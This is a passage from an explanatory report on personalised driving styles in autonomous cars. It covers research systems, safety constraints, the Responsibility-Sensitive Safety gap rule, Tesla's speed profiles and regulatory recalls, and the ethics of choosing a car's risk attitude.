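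The first stage of training matches profiles to driving. One network turns the text of a person's profile into a user embedding. Another turns a short stretch of driving, including the camera images and the driver's actions, into a second list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that the two lists are similar if they come from the same person and different if they don't, a method called contrastive learning. For each stretch of driving, the software calculates:

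probability of the right profile = e^(similarity to the driver's own profile / T) / sum of e^(similarity to each profile / T)

T is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probability. Suppose there are three drivers, T is 0.2, and a stretch of driving has a similarity of 0.8 to its own driver's profile and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others. The probability is 0.93. If the three similarities were equal, the probability would be one in three. Training raises this probability across all the recordings.

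In the second stage, the researchers kept the profile network fixed and trained a driving model to use the embeddings. They started with SimLingo, an existing model that turns camera images into a path and a speed, and their version adds small corrections to SimLingo's speed and steering. For each situation, the model generates four candidate actions, and reinforcement learning rewards those that are closer than the group's average to what the real driver did. To keep the styles distinct, the researchers also trained the model with the embedding of the least similar driver, using a rescaled action as the target.

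A new driver then only needs to fill in the questionnaire. Different profiles produce noticeably different driving. With one driver's profile, the model averaged 8.5 metres a second and kept about 40 metres behind other vehicles, while with another's it averaged 5.6 metres a second and kept about 50 metres behind.

### Why the unseen drivers matter

The researchers used 25 drivers for this training and held out five. To test the result, they grouped all the drivers into clusters by how they had driven. The model then drove 12 routes with each person's profile, and the alignment score was the share of those drives that software assigned to the right cluster.

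*Drive My Way* scored 0.92 (11 of 12 routes) for each of the two training-group drivers in the main comparison and 0.83 (10 of 12) for each of the two unseen drivers. The weight-based method from Surmann and colleagues scored 0.42 and 0.58 for the seen drivers and 0.25 and 0.33 for the unseen ones. It did worse on the unseen drivers even though its weights came from measurements of how the test drivers drove, while *Drive My Way* was given only their questionnaires. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the embedding, because *Drive My Way* also builds on a strong existing driving model.

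The unseen drivers are the best test of configuration before first use, because a manufacturer has no recordings of a new buyer's driving and must rely on the questionnaire. For the other 25 drivers, training paired their profiles with recordings of their driving and rewarded the model for copying it.

Two people are very little evidence for that. Even for one person, 10 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 0.55 and 0.95. The supplement to *Drive My Way* lists ten drivers, with scores from 0.67 to 1.00, but doesn't identify which of the additional six were in the training data. All the participants drove in the same simulator, so even those left out of training resembled the training group in ways that customers may not.

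The result also depended on how the profile network condenses the questionnaire text. When the researchers replaced their method with a plain average, the unseen drivers' scores fell from 0.83 to 0.25 and 0.50.

The score measures whether a drive belongs to the right cluster, which other drivers may share. Ten evaluators compared the model's drives more directly with each person's own, and rated those for the unseen drivers 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 for similarity. But the simulator study by Basu and colleagues showed that a drive similar to a person's own doesn't necessarily satisfy them.

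### What assertive driving costs

*Drive My Way* accepts a style instruction in addition to the user embedding. For each style and type of scenario, a language model proposes reward weights, a preferred speed, comfort limits and a minimum time to collision, and experts then review these values. An aggressive instruction raises the efficiency weight and the preferred speed and lowers the minimum time to collision.

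The researchers tested the styles on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, and ended a drive as soon as the car hit something. The average travel time was 27 seconds with aggressive instructions and 47 seconds with conservative ones. The car completed 67.36% of the routes without an infraction when driving aggressively and 71.56% when driving conservatively, a difference of about nine routes.

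For *PersonaDrive*, a newer system (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026), 15 people drove each of their routes three times, in conservative, neutral and aggressive styles. The instructions for aggressive driving included tailgating and cutting off merging vehicles. While the car drives, the software keeps searching the recordings of the chosen style for the two moments most similar to the current one, and the model uses them as examples. Changing the style only requires searching a different set of recordings.

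| System | Conservative: average speed (m/s) | Conservative: success rate | Aggressive: average speed (m/s) | Aggressive: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, given the name of the style | 7.21 | 65.56% | 7.66 | 65.83% |
| Model with a style label, based on StyleDrive | 6.82 | 61.96% | 7.23 | 60.89% |
| *Drive My Way*, fixed weights | 7.75 | 71.05% | 7.86 | 70.97% |
| *Drive My Way*, weights that vary with style | 6.18 | 71.56% | 7.72 | 67.36% |
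| Srewa and colleagues | 5.05 | 73.57% | 6.05 | 72.56% |

In the first three systems, style made little difference to speed or success. *Drive My Way* with varying weights drove 25% faster in the aggressive style and was the only system with a clear drop in success. The drop is probably real, although SimLingo's success rate varied by about two points between repeated runs of the same test.

PersonaDrive seems to show that a car can drive more assertively with almost no drop in its score. Its aggressive style was 20% faster than its conservative one and scored only one point lower, while its neutral style scored lowest, at 69.50%. But its aggressive car was slower than the conservative car in *Drive My Way*. It also reproduced only part of the human difference in speed, since the participants drove 79% faster when the researchers told them to be aggressive. The small drop in score therefore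 applies to fairly mild assertiveness.

*StyleDrive* reports a similar pattern to *Drive My Way*. When Hao and colleagues forced their best model to use one style in every scene, its collision-avoidance score was 97.4 out of 100 with the aggressive style and 98.2 with the conservative one. The time-to-collision scores differed more, at 92.0 for the aggressive style and 95.0 for the conservative one. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the car, so the test can't show whether they would have made room for an aggressive driver or collided with it.

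How much a style instruction lowers the driving score may also depend on the owner. In the emergency-braking routes of *Drive My Way*, an aggressive instruction lowered the score by two points or less for three of the four drivers. For the fourth, whose profile already produced the fastest car, the score fell from 95 to 84. This could be chance, since each driver had only three routes, but it is a reason to check combinations of settings as well as each setting alone.

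### Penalties and hard limits

The passengers get the shorter journey, but other people share the extra risk. Designers therefore need a safety floor, which they can implement as a penalty in the objective or as a hard constraint.

A penalty lowers the score of a dangerous manoeuvre, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it, as in the example of the tractor. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* that a weighted combination of aims in the reward doesn't guarantee that a car will respect its limits at every moment. Surmann and colleagues' core reward is also such a penalty. Owners can't change it, but a collision is still one penalty among many, and the policy collided with things in testing.

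A penalty is also a poor way to express a firm limit. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* includes a simulated passenger who enjoys speed but can't tolerate motion sickness of 1 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. When this passenger was highly prone to sickness, the software learned weights of 0.61 for speed, 0.33 for smooth acceleration and 0.06 for sickness. These weights worked well in three of four test drives, but in the fourth, sickness stayed above the limit for nearly eight seconds. The weighted sum could represent a preference for less sickness, but it couldn't guarantee that sickness stayed below 1. A minimum distance from a cyclist poses the same problem.

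A hard constraint applies before the scoring, as Mosaic's check does. If the car may never accept a time to collision below 2 seconds, it can no longer overtake the tractor.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) proposes splitting a driving system that learns into two parts. The learned part sets the car's aims, such as which vehicle to overtake and where to drive within the lane, and is responsible for comfort. The second part, which isn't learned, finds the best path for those aims among the paths that meet the safety constraints. An owner's preferences could then shape the first part without changing the second. Kalweit and colleagues also apply the constraints during learning. Their software ignores forbidden actions when it calculates the value of a situation, so the policy learns what works best within the limits.

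*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that hard constraints need accurate models and tend to make a system conservative, but are appropriate when a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a collision. It recommends penalties during training and a hard filter during operation.

The software also needs a fallback for when no manoeuvre satisfies the constraint. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, a separate supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan for collisions and for leaving the road, and replaces the command if the plan fails. It intervened at 1.6% of the control steps during learning. At 49 steps across learning and testing, none of its alternatives passed the check either, so it chose the one that postponed the predicted violation longest. There were no collisions in 3,492 simulated drives.

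However, the emergency manoeuvres sometimes exceeded the car's limits on movement. Sideways acceleration reached 11.7 metres per second squared, more than five times the limit of 2.2. Most of these breaches came from a simple fallback that took over when the planner couldn't find a solution, and the rest came from the supervisor. A hard constraint that applies only to the normal planner can therefore fail in emergencies, when it matters most.

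The owner's preferences also affected how often the car relied on the supervisor. Among passengers highly prone to motion sickness, the supervisor intervened at 4.3% of test steps for one who cared only about speed, and at 0.6% for one who also valued smoothness and avoiding sickness. A car on an assertive setting may stay above the same safety floor as one on a cautious setting but spend more time close to it.

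### A formal rule for following distance

A floor needs an exact definition so that software can check it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, provide one in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of its rules sets the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead that is travelling in the same direction:

minimum gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

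Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's response time. The rule assumes the worst case within stated limits. The vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at a rate of up to B, and the car accelerates at up to a during its response time, then brakes at a rate of at least b. The first three terms add up to the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

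In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 25 metres a second, 30 metres behind a lorry doing 20. If the car takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and both vehicles can brake at 8, the minimum gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 42.25 − 25 = 30 metres, so the car is just far enough away. On a wet road, where the car can rely on braking at only 4 metres per second squared but the lorry might still manage 8, the minimum rises to about 72 metres.

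Once the gap is too short, the car may not exceed the assumed acceleration during its response time, and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, also requires an evasive response whenever the distance isn't safe. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never runs into the vehicle ahead. The car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes too short, the response either restores a safe gap or stops the car before contact.

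Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as safety rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. The proof applies only if the lorry brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. A designer could assume that the lorry might stop instantly, but the minimum gap on the dry road would then be 55 metres, and normal traffic would be impossible if every car kept such gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the assumed values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. The owner's preference would then apply only above the minimum. On the dry road, an owner who wants a gap of 20 metres would get 30, and one who wants 50 would get 50.

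A fixed rule also makes personalised cars easier to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, and that any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again. Each owner's weights change how the planner behaves, so testing every combination on the road is infeasible. The proof of the minimum gap doesn't depend on the weights, so it covers every owner's car as long as the software applies the rule correctly and the proof's assumptions hold.

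## Driving profiles in cars already on sale

Most of the adjustable systems described so far have driven only in simulators. Tesla already sells a cruder kind of adjustment to the public. The owner picks one of five named profiles, and the car drives faster or slower and changes lanes more or less often. Other road users have no say in that choice. Regulators have made Tesla's settings less permissive once in the United States and once in Europe.

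### Tesla's five profiles

To switch on Full Self-Driving for the first time in the United States, an owner must park, find the system in a menu and accept a warning. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, then lists choosing a speed profile as an optional step. An owner who skips it gets the slowest profile, Sloth. The driver can change the profile later by rolling a scroll button on the steering wheel, even while the car is driving itself. The car keeps the last choice for the next trip and links it to that driver's stored profile, so two people who share a car can each have their own speed setting.

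| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Not specified, but uses slower lanes | Minimal |
| Standard | "Normal", adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not specified |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

Sloth is the only profile that Tesla defines by the speed limit. The Model 3 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes it as driving "at or below" the limit, and gives no figure in miles an hour for the other four profiles. The car's speed also depends on posted limits, navigation data, the speed of nearby vehicles and past data from other Teslas, so the same profile can produce different speeds on two roads with the same limit. One Teslarati reviewer thought that Hurry stayed within about 10 miles an hour of the limit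 on highways in version 14.2.1, and noticed abrupt braking when switching down to it from Mad Max.

The profiles replaced a more precise speed control. In an edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for older cars, the owner chooses between Chill, Standard and Hurry, and separately sets a maximum speed offset as a percentage above the detected speed limit. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll button now selects a profile instead of an exact offset, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. This is simpler to use, but it ties speed to lane changing, so an owner can't combine the speed of Hurry with the lane changing of Chill.

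Tesla doesn't tell owners whether its current profiles change following distance, though a car on Mad Max may follow more closely in practice. Drivers of many makes can choose the gap that their adaptive cruise control keeps. Tesla's earlier profiles, introduced in 2021 as Chill, Average and Assertive, changed both following distance and acceleration, according to Not a Tesla App. Tesla's current manual describes its five profiles only in terms of speed and lane changes. It covers following distance, stops at lights and signs, and reactions to pedestrians and cyclists without mentioning the profiles.

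No profile changes who is responsible. The manual tells owners that they are driving at all times, and the cabin camera checks that they are watching the road. The release notes add that the car's speed may differ from the speed limit and that the driver must control it.

Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) interprets the Sloth default as a way to build trust, because first-time users are often alarmed when the car exceeds the speed limit soon after they engage it. The article offers no measurements, but its explanation is consistent with the simulator experiments in which people wanted the car to drive more cautiously than they drove themselves. A cautious default also protects third parties from owners who never open the menu, though not from those who seek out Mad Max.

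### The rolling-stop recall

In January 2022 Tesla agreed to remove the rolling stop, which owners could enable through their profile settings. With it enabled, a car slowed down but didn't halt at all-way stops, junctions where traffic from every direction faces a stop sign.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives seven conditions for a rolling stop:

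1. The owner had enabled the function in the profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

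If any of these conditions failed, the car came to a complete stop.

The report doesn't name the profiles that allowed rolling stops. It dates the function to a software release of 20 October 2020, before the Chill, Average and Assertive profiles of 2021. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* gives the start as October 2021, a year later, although it cites the same report.

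Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January it decided on a recall, which it describes as voluntary. The recall covered 53,822 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving, across all four models then on sale. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* applies to cars in both Canada and the United States. Tesla disabled the function in software version 2021.44.30.15 and promised to keep it disabled in later versions. It planned to send the update over the air from early February, so owners did not have to take their cars to a workshop. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, said the company had found a safety defect and asked them to accept the update if their car was still running older software.

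Conditions 2 to 7 acted as a safety floor, because the owner's preference took effect only at a junction that appeared empty and slow. Tesla also knew of no collision or injury from the function in the 15 months since its release. But this is weak evidence of safety without a count of the rolling stops, and only a limited group of drivers had the software at first. The conditions also relied on the cameras. If a car failed to detect a cyclist, it would treat the junction as if no cyclist were there, and a full stop would give the software and the driver more time to notice the cyclist. In NHTSA's summary of the recall, the defect is only that the car may pass through the junction without first stopping.

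Removing the option did not end incomplete stops. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test software, whichever profile their owners had chosen, because the software could behave unsafely around intersections. Fortune (2023) reported that, for example, it could drive straight on from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely. The software also did not always follow speed limits.

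### What US regulators have said about Mad Max

Tesla released its Mad Max profile in mid-October 2025 with version 14.1.2 of Full Self-Driving, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025). Some drivers soon reported on social media that cars using it could exceed posted speed limits. NHTSA responded that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic laws. SlashGear called this an inquiry, though NHTSA did not describe the profile as a defect or ask Tesla to withdraw it in the statement, which also appears in Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

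The driver's responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because drivers were just as responsible in 2022, when Tesla withdrew rolling stops after meeting with NHTSA. A rolling stop at a stop sign always breaks a traffic rule, whereas Tesla describes Mad Max only as faster than Hurry, so whether it breaks the law depends on the road, the traffic and how closely the driver supervises it. That may make a profile harder to recall than a single function, though NHTSA has not given this as its reason.

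Two NHTSA investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, but not its Mad Max profile specifically. NHTSA opened the first with its *ODI Resume* (2025) on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million cars and concerns traffic violations with Full Self-Driving engaged, such as passing red lights. The agency began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, all from before the release of Mad Max, so none can count as evidence against the profile. In December the agency sent Tesla questions in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) to assess how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. NHTSA (2026) later gave the company until 23 February for part of its answers. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA* (2026), the second investigation, which the agency stepped up in March 2026, covers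 about 3.2 million cars and concerns how the system copes with glare and other poor visibility.

### The European version

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards, whereas in the European Union an authority must approve a system first. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system for the Netherlands in April 2026 and warned that the American and European versions are not comparable. BMW and Ford already had European approvals for hands-off driving on motorways. BMW's approval includes automated lane changes, and Ford's covers its BlueCruise system. The driver remains responsible in all these cars.

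The dispute over Tesla's approval centred on the speed offset, which European drivers could initially set as high as 50% above the detected limit. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that, unlike cruise control, the system doesn't hold the set speed constantly but adapts to the situation and may exceed the limit. Tesla said the offset was there because the car sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise travel too slowly, and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everybody else is speeding. Traficom accepted that drivers need some flexibility but pointed out that the setting also allows deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland. It also doubted whether a deep-learning system would cope with unusually high speeds that its training had not covered.

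On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, a 50% offset allows up to 120 km/h and a 10% offset up to 88. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h, 37 metres from 88 and 69 metres from 120, not counting reaction time. The first reason for the offset might justify a large margin on the rare occasions when the car misreads a sign, but it doesn't justify leaving that margin available on every road.

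Germany got Tesla to limit the speed offset to 10% in October, and RDW approved the change on 3 November, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The offset now returns to zero every time the car starts. An American owner's choice of Mad Max carries over from one trip to the next, but a European owner who wants to exceed the speed limit must set the offset again on each drive. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* describes a further update that requires the driver to confirm any maximum speed above the value on the display and makes the on-screen speed-limit sign pulse red while the car is over the limit. Tesla has also dropped the name Full Self-Driving in Europe, where RDW now lists the system as Tesla Assisted Driving.

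Neither RDW's explanation of its approval nor Traficom's assessment mentions Sloth, Mad Max or the profiles between them, so they don't show whether European owners have the same profiles. If they do, the 10% limit should make a fast profile much more restricted than it is in America. Tesla appears to vary the profiles by country. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven listed Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry, but not Mad Max.

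The European settings are still provisional. France, which had objected to the system's speed and its monitoring of drivers, now intends to vote for approval on 15 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would also cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

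### Crashes by profile

None of these decisions was based on published crash rates for each setting. The closest figure is in RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which reports that by June 2026 nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define "relevant incident" or say how much of the distance was driven at each speed offset.

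Even if no incident occurred over that distance, the risk could still be substantial. A standard statistical rule for records with no incidents puts the upper 95% limit on the rate at three divided by the distance, which here is one incident per 8 million kilometres. If owners drove a tenth of the distance with a high offset, the limit for that setting would be one per 800,000 kilometres. The record also includes drivers' interventions, so it reflects the combined performance of the car and an attentive human.

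Comparing two profiles would take far more driving. If cars on a cautious profile crash once per million kilometres and an assertive profile raises that rate by 20%, researchers would need about 430 million kilometres on each profile, roughly 18 times the Dutch total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also have to separate the effect of the profile from that of its users, since people who choose Mad Max may drive on different roads, at different hours, and supervise the car less carefully. Hard braking and driver takeovers are much more frequent than crashes, so comparing their rates by profile on the same roads could give an answer sooner. Tesla must now report to RDW every month instead of every year, and RDW could ask for those figures by profile and road.

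## Setting how much risk the car takes, and for whom

When a car drives between a lorry and a cyclist, its position in the lane divides the risk between its passengers and the cyclist. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) cites a Google patent for a car that could move away from a lorry even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other side. The patent also mentions leaving more room for vulnerable road users. An owner could influence such choices through two settings.

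One setting is the owner's risk attitude, which is how they choose between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average outcome. For example, one route might always take five minutes longer, while another is usually clear but occasionally has an hour's jam. The owner bears the delay either way, so the choice doesn't affect anyone else's interests. The other setting is how the car divides risk between its passengers and third parties such as cyclists. A timid owner may be generous or selfish towards strangers, so neither setting determines the other.

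A single slider from "cautious" to "bold" would confuse caution about being late with caution about crashing. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a person who is very averse to the risk of being late. Their car might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because that gives it the best chance of arriving on time, even though it makes a crash more likely.

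### Risk attitude as a number

Software typically handles uncertainty by multiplying the penalty for each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A planner that minimises this average is risk neutral. Suppose one manoeuvre has a certain penalty of 1, and another has a 1% chance of a penalty of 90 and otherwise no penalty. The second averages 0.9, so a risk-neutral planner chooses it. A risk-averse owner may reasonably prefer the first because it rules out the penalty of 90.

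These costs measure how bad an outcome is, which may not be proportional to minutes or money. For an owner with a flight to catch, a 90-minute delay may be 500 times as bad as a one-minute delay. With that cost, even a risk-neutral planner would avoid the gamble. Engineers can therefore capture much of an owner's caution by getting the costs right, and they need a separate risk setting only for the rest.

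*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes several theories that allow for such a setting. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's version, a gamble with two possible outcomes has the value:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the person is risk neutral, and the gamble above is worth −90 + 0.99 × 90 = −0.9. If r(p) = p², it is worth −90 + 0.9801 × 90, or about −1.8, which is worse than a sure −1. The exponent could be the owner's setting. In this example, any exponent above about 1.1 makes the car take the sure cost.

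*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a standard test economists use to measure risk attitude. People make ten choices between a safer lottery, with prizes of $2.00 and $1.60, and a riskier one, with prizes of $3.85 and $0.10. The chance of winning each lottery's higher prize rises from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches, while a risk-averse person switches later. In the original experiments, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse. Results vary between methods and contexts, so a buyer's choices about small sums of money may be a poor guide to how they want a car to handle danger.

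### Thoma's moral proxy problem

It is also unclear whose risk attitude the car should have. Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A self-driving car isn't morally responsible for its choices, so it makes them as a proxy for some human. That human could be the owner, who would otherwise have been driving, or a designer or regulator, who sets the behavior of many cars at once.

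In her example, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car carrying two people is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes.

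Thoma expects that, even after reflection, many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. She considers this choice neither irrational nor immoral. If the car acts for its owner, it should therefore be able to make the same choice, for instance through a personal risk setting.

A regulator has to consider all the cars together. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. Thoma puts the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 at roughly 0.7%. For a regulator, insisting on the "safe" option of staying in the lane looks unreasonable, because it would almost certainly kill more people.

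The gamble with a cost of 90 works the same way. Over a million choices, the sure option costs 1,000,000. The gamble costs about 900,000, with a standard deviation of about 9,000, so it will almost certainly cost less. Thoma concludes that a car acting for a designer or regulator should be risk neutral, while a car acting for its owner may need to be risk averse.

She doesn't say which of them the car should serve. Copying owners' caution would almost certainly produce worse results overall. Imposing risk neutrality would make cars take gambles that their owners would refuse on reflection, and would give companies or governments control over decisions that drivers used to make.

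### When averaging is a good argument

The argument depends on the number of choices. Even across 100 choices, the gamble has about a 26% chance of turning out worse than the sure option. An owner who faces a kind of risk only a few times in their life can't rely on the outcomes averaging out. For small, frequent risks, such as minor delays, Thoma notes that risk neutrality may be preferable even from the owner's perspective.

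Thoma also assumes that the choices are independent and that the probabilities are known. But cars with the same software may all make the same mistake. If the true chance of losing 90 is 1.2% rather than 1%, a million gambles lose about 1,080,000 in total, and the sure option would have been better. Because luck averages out over many repetitions, the loss from a shared error is practically certain. A regulator could therefore have good reason to require a margin of caution even if it is not risk averse.

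A lower total is also harder to defend when the harms fall on different people. If a million people each face the gamble once, about 10,000 of them lose 90, and no one loses the average amount. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes a dispute among contractualists, who hold that rules must be justifiable to each person. Some judge a rule by the risks it gives each person beforehand, and others by what happens to each person afterwards. Someone who loses 90 to save others a cost of 1 each has a much stronger complaint on the second view. Thoma sets aside the fair distribution of risk. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that fair distribution and taking risks for another person are closely connected problems, and that a principle for the second should build on how to distribute benefits and burdens across people.

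Thoma's lane change is easier to justify than the gamble with a cost of 90 if both are judged by the risks people face beforehand. Suppose you were equally likely to be the pedestrian or either person in the other car. Your chance of dying would be 0.1% if the car stayed in its lane and about 0.07% if it changed. However risk averse you were, you would prefer the lane change because it gives you a better chance of survival. In the other gamble, each person chooses between a small sure cost and a small chance of a large one, so a risk-averse person still has reason to refuse. The argument for the lane change is weaker if some people could never be in one of the positions, for example because they never travel by car, though those people would benefit from the lane change here.

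Owners who never agreed to the averaging can object that they each bear the risk, while the benefit is a lower total cost across all owners. If the costs are financial, the manufacturer could address this by charging each of a million owners 0.95 and paying 90 to everyone who loses. The fees would almost certainly cover the payments, and every owner would pay less than the sure cost of 1. This works for delays and minor damage but not for deaths, because compensation can't restore a life.

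The owner's objection also applies only where the owner bears the risk. In Thoma's lane-change example, only other people can die. As she points out, overruling somebody is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. The owner's distaste for killing two people at once is a poor reason to expose a pedestrian to three times the risk each person in the other car would face.

### Who is responsible for the gamble

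Thoma doubts that designers and users can share responsibility for what an automated system does, as many writers hold, if the two would have chosen differently. It seems unfair to blame designers for the total number of deaths if cars copy their owners' caution and more people die. But if cars are risk neutral, an owner could be blamed for a gamble they would have refused, which also seems unfair. Anyone held responsible for a choice has some claim to have it made from their own perspective, and a single design can't satisfy both designers and owners when they disagree.

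Clatterbuck and colleagues defend shared responsibility but don't answer this argument directly. They think responsibility depends partly on who was supervising the car, and they compare two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla driver was supposed to be watching the road. In the other, a Google car hit a bus, and they assume its occupant could not supervise it. They think it reasonable to hold the user accountable for the Tesla crash and Google at least partly responsible for the other. But supervision matters only once the car is on the road, and by then somebody has already chosen its risk attitude.

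Their list of possible designs is more helpful, and runs from copying the user's risk attitude completely to giving every car the same fixed attitude. In between, a developer could copy the user's attitude within limits, or offer a menu of fixed attitudes. With a menu, the manufacturer would be responsible for the options and the owner for the choice between them. A menu would not solve Thoma's other problem, that cautious choices across a fleet could still produce the worse total outcome.

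A reader commenting on Thoma's (2021) *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* points out that if either choice is reasonable for an owner, taking the owner's perspective doesn't tell a designer which one to program. A personal setting avoids this problem only for owners who state a preference. For everyone else, Buchak has proposed using the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also deprives people of the chance of a better outcome. Buchak's rule seems a sensible default for a first ride, because extra caution usually adds only a few minutes and the owner can change the setting afterwards.

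### How Germans positioned the car

Krügel and Uhl used an interactive picture to study how people divide risk. It showed a self-driving car between two other road users, and participants could move the car left or right in 99 steps. Bars showed the chance of hitting each road user, which grew exponentially as the car moved from the middle towards them, so the overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle. Participants were to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved.

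The online survey ran in December 2021 with a sample that represented Germans aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and federal state. Each person saw one of 29 situations, which varied in the number of people in the neighbouring cars, whether one neighbour was a cyclist, and whether the participant was a passenger in the yellow car. According to Krügel and Uhl's (2022) preprint, 4,104 people took part, but only the 1,807 who answered two comprehension questions correctly could finish. The results therefore cover only people who understood the task, who may differ from those who didn't.

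On average, people moved the yellow car away from the vehicle with more people in it. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left it in the middle. When the yellow car was empty, changing the neighbouring cars from one person each to five in one and one in the other shifted it by about 9 steps, according to the fitted trend, which is less than a fifth of the way from the middle to the edge. People gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant when there was one person on each side (p = 0.088).

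The shift was about 6 steps when participants imagined themselves in the yellow car. They accepted a higher chance of their own death to make a crash with the fuller car less likely. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, by contrast, people wanted their own car to protect them at all costs. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the shift, since 99 of 108 participants in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest for the yellow car.

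The finding is solid evidence that people say they would accept some risk for others. It is weaker evidence that being in the car makes no difference, because the survey could have missed a moderate effect. The risk was also imaginary and very small. Krügel and Uhl suggest an experiment in which participants lose real money if "their" car crashes.

Participants' positions don't reveal their risk attitudes either. Moving away from five people can reduce the average number of deaths, so a risk-neutral person might do it too. As a separate measure of risk attitude in the preprint, participants said what they would pay for a coin toss that might win them 100 euros. They offered 12.86 euros on average, far below the gamble's average value of 50, but their answers did not predict where they put the car. One hypothetical bet is a crude measure, but the result supports asking owners about the two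 settings separately.

### A planner that divides risk by formula

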